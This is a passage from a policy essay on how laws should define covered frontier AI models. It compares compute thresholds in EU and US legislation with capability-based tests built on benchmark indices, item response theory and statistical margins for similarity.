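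More surprisingly, DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model, came third from the bottom because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised this fault and called the exercise a proof of concept. But a regulator relying on the score would have excluded one of the stronger models in the sample, so officials would need to examine individual runs as well as scores.

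The proposal would have the regulator review the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. That schedule would be demanding, because the European Commission has struggled to revise the compute threshold alone. In 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission had not committed to a change by April, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the official text as of 27 July 2026.

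The Commission can change this number without a new act of the European Parliament, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Raising the number would be less risky in Europe than in the United States, because the Commission could still designate a capable model that fell below it. But the Commission would no longer be notified automatically by the providers of those models, so it would depend more on its own ability to find them.

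### How compute came to decide in American law

The United States briefly had a capability definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023), since revoked. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws for cyberattacks. The definition tested for dangerous rather than general capability, so a model could be excellent at law and literature without meeting it.

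Until the Commerce Department wrote a detailed definition, the order's reporting duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The state laws later adopted the 10^26 figure for general-purpose models but left out the description of dangerous abilities that the figure was meant to stand in for.

California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This matters for reasoning models, whose developers may use a lot of computing power on such training.

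Capability still appears in SB 53, but only after coverage is decided. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Covered developers must consider these abilities, but the law doesn't require developers below the threshold to check for them. The strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a very efficient model is outside them because it falls below both the coverage threshold and the revenue cutoff.

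A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This sensibly exempts a startup that makes small changes to a large open model, but it also seems to exempt one that distils a large model into a small one of nearly equal ability.

New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models and, like the final version of SB 1047, required the compute to cost at least $100 million. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Dropping the cost requirement widened the law, because falling prices could no longer take large models out of scope, but dropping distilled models narrowed it where compute is the least reliable measure of capability. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as California.

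The three states have a good practical reason to agree, since a developer can then make one calculation for all of them. But all three also overlook the same thing. Maldonado notes that SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment of its definition, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold directly.

### Why the FRONTIER Act can only shrink its coverage

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the main federal proposal to use the 10^26 figure. It has been introduced and referred to committee, so it imposes no duties yet. The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with large revenues and spending on AI would also have to publish a risk framework and undergo audits, and the largest would need continuing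 assessment by a licensed outside body.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Raising it from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, for example, would remove every model between the two figures from coverage and add none. This could fix over-inclusion if many of the models removed posed no serious risk, but it could not fix under-inclusion, because a model that matched the leading models with 10^25 FLOP would be outside the law at 10^26 and at every higher threshold.

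The bill's instructions for using this power could call for changes that the power does not allow. The Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances allow dangerous abilities to appear at lower compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the Under Secretary concluded that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous, this power could not be used to cover them, and Congress would have to amend the law.

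A one-way power assures smaller developers that an agency can't gradually extend its authority to them, and it leaves any expansion to elected legislators. That is defensible in a law concerned with burdens on business, but the FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent catastrophes, and the same limit would apply to its emergency procedure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Since "frontier model" means one above the compute threshold, the Secretary could not use this procedure against an equally dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though other federal powers might apply.

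The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning external audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It would therefore probably block a state from using a capability test to extend those duties to efficient models.

The draft bill that Anthropic wrote and David Sacks attacked in October 2026 would start from 10^25 FLOP instead, which would cover models with a tenth of the compute. By Ho's best guess about how fast compute requirements are falling, the lower threshold would take about a year longer to become outdated.

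### Who should keep the definition current?

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write the definition. The center would consult industry and base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. It would also develop a process for updating the definition regularly. Such a definition could cover models that are now wrongly left out and exclude those wrongly included, and a single federal version would keep legal definitions from diverging.

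Maldonado cites the European definition as a precedent but proposes a different test. The European test covers models that are among the most advanced, while Maldonado's would cover models with abilities connected with particular harms, much as Executive Order 14110 did. A model could rank near the top overall but be weak in biology because its developer removed the subject from its training data. The European test would probably cover that model, but Maldonado's might not if the model was also weak at cyberattacks and the other abilities on the list. Excluding it would be more precise if the list of harms was complete, but worse if the danger came from something nobody had listed.

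The main argument for using compute is certainty. *Legal Considerations* warns that an unclear definition harms everyone, because some companies will comply when they don't need to and others will break the law by accident. A capability definition could lead to both errors unless the agency publishes a usable test.

The European experience also gives some reason to doubt that an agency with the power to update a definition will use it. The Commission has had the authority and the scientific advice to change the Act's threshold, and governments have urged it to act, but the threshold was the same in July 2026 as when the Act was published two years earlier. An American agency might move faster, but it would face similar pressure from companies that wanted to be exempt and critics who wanted them covered.

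A statute can use compute to decide who must notify the government and capability to decide who is finally covered. European law works roughly this way, and its structure seems better than any of the American ones because it allows regulators to exempt individual models that were wrongly covered and add ones that were wrongly left out. Congress could copy it while keeping 10^26 FLOP as the notification threshold. The agency would then need a measure of capability good enough to justify adding a model over its developer's objection.

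## Can general capability be measured as one quantity?

A test of "similar general capability" assumes that models can be ranked from least to most capable. Such a ranking is possible because models' strengths are closely related, so a model that is strong in chemistry is usually strong in programming too. If those strengths were unrelated, someone would have to decide how much each subject should count before calling one model more capable overall. A single scale can separate this year's best models from last year's, but it is much less reliable for two models released a few months apart, which is the comparison most likely to end in a dispute.

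### Why scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median agreement between two benchmarks was 0.73. Agreement was typically 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics, and not much lower, at 0.68, for two in different fields.

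Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and developed factor analysis to study it. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why many test scores are correlated. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. With either method, researchers usually report the share of variance that the first factor or component explains. If that share were 100%, one number per model would be enough to predict its score on every benchmark.

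A single factor explains a large share of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. It also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models, and reports that the general factor in human intelligence usually explains only 40% to 60%.

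The 90% figure is probably the least informative of these. Its five benchmarks all consist of short written problems, and two of them cover mathematics, so one number summarises them well, as you would expect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of video understanding and of operating a computer, and the first component captured only about half the variance. The comparison is inexact because Epoch had to estimate missing scores, but a single number should explain less as the tests become more varied.

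Researchers don't agree that one factor is enough, either. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one. It attributes the conflict partly to test sets that cover too little of what models can do. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but that two more explained more than they would in random data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but scores on two knowledge tests were still correlated after that factor was removed.

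*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the most extreme disagreement between two benchmarks, a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of short programming tasks and a hard test of general knowledge. It concludes that the two skills are nearly independent. But it required only five models to calculate a correlation, and with a sample that small the true value could be almost anything.

High correlations also depend on which models researchers include. In a school with pupils aged six to eighteen, arithmetic scores and running speeds would be strongly correlated because older pupils do better at both. Within one class, most of that correlation would disappear. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. *Quantifying construct validity in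 large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that the dominant factor partly reflects model size.

A regulator applying a similarity clause would compare models within one class. The published shares of variance therefore overstate how well a single number would support that comparison.

A more fundamental disagreement is about what the general factor is. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all at once.

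If one underlying ability drives performance across tasks (the "deep" view), a regulator could measure a model's general capability and infer much about its untested skills. If skills improve together only because developers work on all of them (the "contingent" view), that inference would hold only while developers continued to do so, and a company could build a model that was excellent at one dangerous task and ordinary at the rest. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent view, partly because developers are spending heavily on specialised training data, though it acknowledges that this spending would also make sense if the training carried over to other tasks.

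### How to put different tests on one scale

Correlated scores are not yet a scale. Testers don't run every model on every benchmark, and 40% on a hard test may be a better result than 60% on an easy one. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, deals with both problems. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The chance that the model answers a question correctly is then

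P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. A steeper slope makes the chance rise faster as ability passes that point, so the benchmark separates models on either side of it more sharply.

The table applies the formula to three invented models and three invented benchmarks.

| Model | School (a = 2, b = −1) | College (a = 1, b = 1) | Research (a = 1, b = 3) |
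|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (θ = 0) | 88.1% | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| Birch (θ = 2) | 99.8% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Cedar (θ = 3) | 99.97% | 88.1% | 50.0% |

For Birch on College, a(θ − b) is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%.

School is saturated, meaning the best models score too close to 100% for the benchmark to distinguish them. If each benchmark has 200 questions, Birch should miss about half a question on School on average and Cedar less than a tenth of one, so the most likely result is two perfect scores. One mistake in the answer key would affect the scores more than the real difference between the models does. On Research, the same two models should get about 54 and 100 questions right, a gap too large to be due to chance. School scores still show that Ash is weaker than the other two.

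The information one question gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. For Cedar, this is 0.25 on Research and about 0.0013 on School. It would take more than 180 School questions to learn as much about Cedar as from one Research question, even though School has the steeper slope.

In practice, the abilities are unknown, and statisticians estimate them from the scores. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). Ash's 26.9% on College converts to −1 and Cedar's 88.1% to 2, so with a slope of 1, Cedar's ability is three units above Ash's. Cedar's 50% on Research shows that the difficulty of Research equals Cedar's ability. Ash's ability must therefore be three units below the difficulty of Research, even though Ash never took that test. A computer finds the values for all the models and benchmarks that together best fit the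 whole set of scores.

Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave each predicted score unchanged, so whoever builds an index has to choose the zero point. They also have to choose the size of a unit.

Real benchmarks also become less precise as they saturate. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Under simplified assumptions, a score of 50% would locate an AI model on Epoch AI's index to within 0.75 points either way, but a score of 95% would do so only to within 4 points.

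### The two main indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests and others from independent leaderboards or developers' reports. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before a model gets a rating, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are too easy or too hard for them.

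A benchmark automatically gets more weight when its difficulty is close to the model's ability and its slope is steep. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a programming test. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range.

Epoch calculates a range of plausible index scores for each model and publishes the average with a 90% interval. If the statistical assumptions hold, the true score has a 90% chance of lying inside that interval. The table shows the four highest scores among models released by early August 2026, and the score of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

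| Model | Released (2026) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |

The order of the top four is close to meaningless, because only 1.4 points separate the first from the fourth and each score could easily be off by three. If the errors are independent, two of these models need to be a little over four points apart to be told apart with 90% confidence. Kimi K3 is about five points behind Claude Fable 5, so that gap is probably real. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because Epoch places all these models by extrapolating from the same two fixed points, so differences between them may be somewhat more certain than this calculation suggests.

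Epoch found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, four points is between three and four months of progress. That is precise enough for some legal purposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and an index with an error of a few months can apply that definition to most models. But about 20 of the models in Epoch's data are within two points of the cutoff, which is too close for the index to determine which side they fall on.

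A model's score can also change even if the model doesn't. Epoch AI scored Meta's Muse Spark at 154.6 in one set of results and 152.6 in a later one. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so new results or a revised method can shift any of them. A law that relied on a live index would have to specify which day's figures counted.

Even with these errors, the index would catch models that a compute threshold misses. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a figure it calls speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24. The estimate for Grok 4 is about 86 times larger, yet Kimi K2.5 scores about a point higher on the index. California's compute threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is also below the European threshold.

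Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a simpler approach. Its index averages nine evaluations, using weights the company chose. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Most of the knowledge-work score comes from simulated business projects in which a model reads large collections of files and produces finished documents. Other AI models grade part of this work, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose products the index ranks. The company uses several graders to reduce the bias, but a developer contesting a legal decision would probably object to being judged by a competitor's model.

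In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on this index at its highest setting, according to the company's page on the model, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Equal weights are easy to explain, but different weights can change the score a great deal. In the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's breakdown, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. If knowledge work counted for 55% and each of the others for 15%, the total would be about 32. With science at 55% instead, it would be about 21. A regulator who cared mainly about help with weapons would have good reason to give science more weight, while one who cared about economic effects might favor knowledge work.

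Neither index measures capability in equal units. Epoch says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any existing measure has this property, and compares the ECI to IQ, which ranks people without showing that each extra point adds the same amount of intelligence. This objection doesn't affect the ranking of models, but it is a problem for a clause that covers anything within, say, five points of a reference model, since five points may not represent the same difference in capability in 2028 as in 2026.

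### What one number leaves out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model. One way to see how much information is lost is to predict each benchmark score from the model's overall ability and look at the errors. In the paper, these predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

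Some of the remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software bugs and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI found something similar in its component analysis, where models scored high on the second component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised the description as Claude. The component was only borderline significant, so it is modest evidence, but it fits what people know of Anthropic's priorities and suggests that a developer's choices can give even a frontier model a lopsided profile.

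The mismatch is far larger between models and people. Most humans score almost perfectly on some visual and abstract puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that no single number can reproduce both orderings, and uses four instead. A similarity clause avoids this larger mismatch because it compares models only with other models. But a single scale works only for test-takers whose strengths come in roughly the same proportions, and a model trained in an unusual way might not fit.

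An index based on average scores can also hide how reliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 problems that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The problems came in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants of a problem.

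Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time. But models also differed widely in consistency. Nearly every model could solve nearly every family at least once, but the gap between solving it once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 percentage points for the best model to 80 for the worst. Models with similar best results can therefore perform very differently in practice.

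The measure a regulator should prefer depends on the danger. Someone using a model to find a flaw in software can run it a hundred times and keep the attempt that works, so the model's best performance matters most. A long attack that a model carries out unsupervised can fail at any step, so it depends much more on consistency.

Scores also change with the way evaluators run a model. Epoch AI has got different results from published ones on the same benchmark, which it attributes to differences in settings that testers often don't report. DeepSeek-R1 scored low in the Joint Research Centre's demonstration because of an output limit, although the ECI puts it about ten points above GPT-4o, the demonstration's reference model. An error in the testing setup can therefore exceed the published intervals, which are calculated on the assumption that the scores going into the index are sound.

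It can also be unclear which model a score belongs to. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Instant at 143.6, GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, so products with the same version number span 18 points, or more than a year of progress at the frontier. Yet Epoch AI reports a single score for GPT-5.5 at every level of reasoning effort, from lowest to highest. A capability test for legal use would need to specify the tools and computing budget. For catastrophic risk, it is sensible to test the strongest setup that a determined user could afford.

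### Do dangerous skills follow general capability?

In a law on catastrophic risk, a general capability index matters only as a proxy for dangerous skills such as cyberattack and weapons design, and the indices mostly don't measure these skills directly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

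Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of the cyber index, based on about fifteen benchmarks, to examine Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

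Cyber skill rises with the general progress of AI, but individual models can be well ahead of the trend. The seven-month lead is about twice the gap the general index needs to distinguish two models. The finding doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than its general capability would predict, because Epoch compared the model with a trend over time, and the model may have been ahead in other fields too. Epoch's method also can't show whether cyber skills are growing faster than general ability in the long run, because it scales each specialised index to rise at the same pace as the general one.

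Cyber skill includes more than one ability. Epoch judged Mythos Preview clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw, but was less sure that it was better at finding flaws. Companies using the model reported a surge of newly discovered flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

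Results on a benchmark of complete cyberattacks, which Epoch also collected, suggest another difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, both with general scores of about 153, completed none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8, at 158, completed 17%. The model with the higher general score was more dangerous, as a general index would predict, but the skill went from undetectable to substantial over about five points. Three models are too few to establish how quickly the skill rises with the general score. If such a steep rise is typical, though, an error of three points in the index could determine whether a regulator regards a model as harmless or as a serious threat.

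The link is weakest for specialised systems. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A biological design tool of the sort that worries Pistillo and colleagues would probably get no score, because it couldn't take four general benchmarks. SB 1047's drafters might reply that they never meant to cover such tools, which is reasonable for a law about general-purpose models. But a law meant to prevent catastrophes from any kind of AI can't use general capability as its only trigger.

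Among general-purpose models, dangerous skills seem to follow general capability closely enough that an agency could use an index to choose which models to examine. But a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe, particularly if its developer has trained it heavily in one risky field. The agency would need to test for dangerous skills directly and have the power to cover a model based on those results, even if its general score was unremarkable.

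## Similar to which model, and how close?

An official applying a "similar capability" test needs a reference model and a margin, meaning the largest shortfall that still counts as similar. Both affect which developers the law covers, and the choice of reference matters more every year.

### A fixed, moving or leading reference

The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 used a fixed reference, the performance of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, uses a reference that moves with time. In *Our mission*, it counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model "widely deployed for at least 12 months". Brundage and colleagues use nearly the same window, a year behind the state of the art, but apply it to whole systems as well as models. The EU's AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models at the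 time.

Suppose the best model scores 100 on an invented scale at the end of 2024, and the best score then rises by 10 points a year. One of four developers always leads, and the others stay six months, two years and five years behind. The table gives the lowest score that each test covers and the number of developers whose newest model reaches it. The last column allows a shortfall of 2 points.

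| End of year | Best score | Fixed 2024 reference | 12-month window | Best model of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 100 (1 developer) | 90 (2 developers) | 98 (1 developer) |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 (3 developers) | 110 (2 developers) | 118 (1 developer) |
| 2029 | 150 | 100 (4 developers) | 140 (2 developers) | 148 (1 developer) |

If the reference model is fixed, each developer comes into scope once it catches up, so the law ends up covering everyone. Something like this has already happened on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1, the best model of 2024 in Epoch AI's table, scores 142.8, while GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models from March 2026, scores 146.2. By September 2026 the leader, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 166, according to Epoch AI.

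The other two tests keep the list short, but they drop models that are still as dangerous as before. Suppose a model that scores 100 can give serious help with a cyberattack. The leader's 2024 model leaves the 12-month window at the end of 2025, and it stops counting as one of the best within about ten weeks. A law could prevent this by making coverage permanent once a model qualifies. But the developer two years behind will release its own model that scores 100 at the end of 2026. Neither test will ever cover that model, although it can do the same harm and may come from a company with fewer safety staff.

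This is acceptable if defences have improved by then, or if the older models are so widely available that one more adds little risk. Neither is certain to happen in time. For a law about catastrophic harm, it seems better to keep the old reference until an authority finds that models at that level no longer need the duties. If the authority is unwilling to make that finding, the list will grow just as it does under a fixed reference.

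A window measured in time also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that if general capability scores rose more slowly, very few systems would be in scope, and that the reverse would happen if they rose faster. On the invented scale, if the frontier gained only 2 points a year, a developer that stayed 5 points behind would fall outside the window. But if the leaders stalled while other developers kept improving, more developers would enter the window. Slow progress would also make the test harder to apply, because a measurement error of a few points could then equal more than a year of progress.

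The Forum uses its definition to decide which companies can join, and deliberately made it wider than the current state of the art so that more of them could contribute. Companies that apply want to qualify, but a legal definition gives them a reason to avoid qualifying, so its wording would face much closer scrutiny. They might dispute the phrase "widely deployed", for example. A developer could offer its best model only to selected customers, and that model would not raise the Forum's standard, however capable it was.

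"The most advanced models" is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify how many models to include. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven as of May: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. Each comes from a different developer, which is a natural way to describe the industry but not a ranking by capability. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 isn't on the list, although it scores 156.1 on Epoch AI's index, a point above Muse Spark. Epoch also estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put one of the seven just below the European compute threshold and far below the American ones.

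A fixed reference is also hard to use in practice, because the tests that suited the reference model become too easy for its successors. When SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models over several years, it used different benchmarks for each era and set the best result in each to 100. Those scores show which models were ahead at the time, but not whether a model from 2026 is better than one from 2024. An agency would need an index that links old and new tests, or a working copy of the reference model to run on the new tests. The law should probably require someone to keep that copy, since companies retire old models.

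### Was there a 2024 model to compare with?

The model that SB 1047 used as its fixed reference may not have existed. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. If a model counts as produced only once it is released, nobody produced a reference model in 2024.

But the draft referred to a model "trained" with that much compute in 2024, and xAI probably did much of the training that year. One commenter inferred from xAI's statements that its first 100,000 chips were ready by early September 2024 and that pre-training had ended by January. On the assumptions behind Epoch's compute forecast, 100,000 chips can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If the main run began by the end of November, Grok 3 would therefore have passed the threshold before the new year. A court would have had to decide whether a model is "trained" when it passes the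 threshold, when training ends or when the developer releases it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month. Epoch AI first estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for the reference class, but Epoch AI's later table gives 3.8 × 10^26. OpenAI knows the true figure, but a smaller company checking whether its own model was similar to GPT-4.5 would not know whether GPT-4.5 belonged to the reference class.

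If the class was empty and a court read the clause literally, no model could be similar to anything in it, so the comparison test would cover nobody. Mowshowitz reads the clause as meaning the expected result of a state-of-the-art run of that size. His reading is the sensible one because it gives the clause a purpose even if the class was empty.

Someone has to estimate how capable a hypothetical model would have been. xAI's Grok 2 was trained with about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 130.8 on Epoch's index, while Grok 3 was trained with about 3.5 × 10^26 and scores 139.2. If scores rise by the same amount each time compute doubles, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would score about 135. A 2024 model might score slightly lower, because Grok 3 also benefited from newer methods.

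However, OpenAI had released o1, an early reasoning model, by December 2024. Its score of 142.8 came largely from a new kind of training. If "state of the art" includes that technique, the imaginary model should score at least 143 rather than 135. The difference equals about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025 with a score of 139.9, falls between the two figures. Naming an actual model in the law would avoid this argument, but the reference point would still stay fixed as models improve.

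### Who has to prove similarity?

A model that scores three points below its reference could be slightly weaker or just as good, because the scores contain error. The usual statistical test measures how unlikely the results would be if the two models were equal. If the results aren't unlikely enough, the difference is called "not significant". This doesn't show that the models are equal, since a short or careless evaluation will rarely produce a significant difference between any two models.

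An equivalence test assumes that the models differ by more than a stated margin and treats them as similar only if the results rule this out. A coverage test should also include models that are better than the reference, so its results need only rule out that the new model is worse by more than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Suppose the margin for similarity is 5 points and the measured difference between two models could be off by 4 points either way, which is roughly the error in Epoch's index. If the authority had to prove similarity, it could cover only models measured at most 1 point behind, since a model measured 1 point behind could really be 5 points behind. If the developer had to prove that its model was not similar, it would avoid coverage only if the model was measured more than 9 points behind.

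| Rule for covering a model | Largest measured shortfall covered (error of 4 points) | Largest measured shortfall covered (error of 8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| The authority must show it is within 5 points | 1 | None; it must measure at least 3 points ahead |
| It is not significantly worse than the reference | 4 | 8 |
| The best estimate puts it within 5 points | 5 | 5 |
| The developer must show it is more than 5 points behind | 9 | 13 |

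With the smaller error, the strictest and loosest rules are 8 points apart, or about seven months of progress. Poor testing helps the developer if the authority has to prove that the models are similar. If the developer has to prove that they are not, poor testing hurts it, which gives it a reason to cooperate with precise tests. That cooperation matters because the developer controls access to the model. But having to prove this would be a heavy burden on a small company whose model was far from the frontier, so it makes sense to require it only for models that a cheaper test has already picked out.

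The EU AI Act roughly divides the burden of proof by training compute, placing it on the provider above 10^25 FLOP and on the Commission below that. But the Act sets no margin in benchmark points for counting two models as similar, so each side could choose one that suited its case.

A margin in points would also need a fixed version of the index. Epoch AI once described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its later table those two models are 2.7 points apart. With a 5-point margin, o3 would count as similar to GPT-5 on the later scale but not on the earlier one, though neither model had changed.

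### Six models under the different tests

Epoch AI's table gives compute estimates and index scores for five well-known models from 2025. It predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Range of plausible scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 | 137.4 to 145.2 |
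| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 | 136.3 to 145.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 | 135.1 to 142.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.1 | 129.7 to 138.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 have almost the same score, although Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much compute. Much of R1's strength came from reasoning training, which DeepSeek applied to an earlier model, V3. By Epoch's figures, this training added only about 6% to the compute but raised the score by nearly 7 points from V3's 133.1.

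Even so, an authority might struggle to prove that R1 was similar to Grok 3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, R1's true score could be anywhere from about 6 points below Grok 3's to 7 points above it. The authority would narrowly fail to show that R1 was within 5 points of Grok 3, even though R1 scored higher. The errors are probably partly shared, which would make the proof easier, but the example is still a good reason not to set a margin close to the measurement error.

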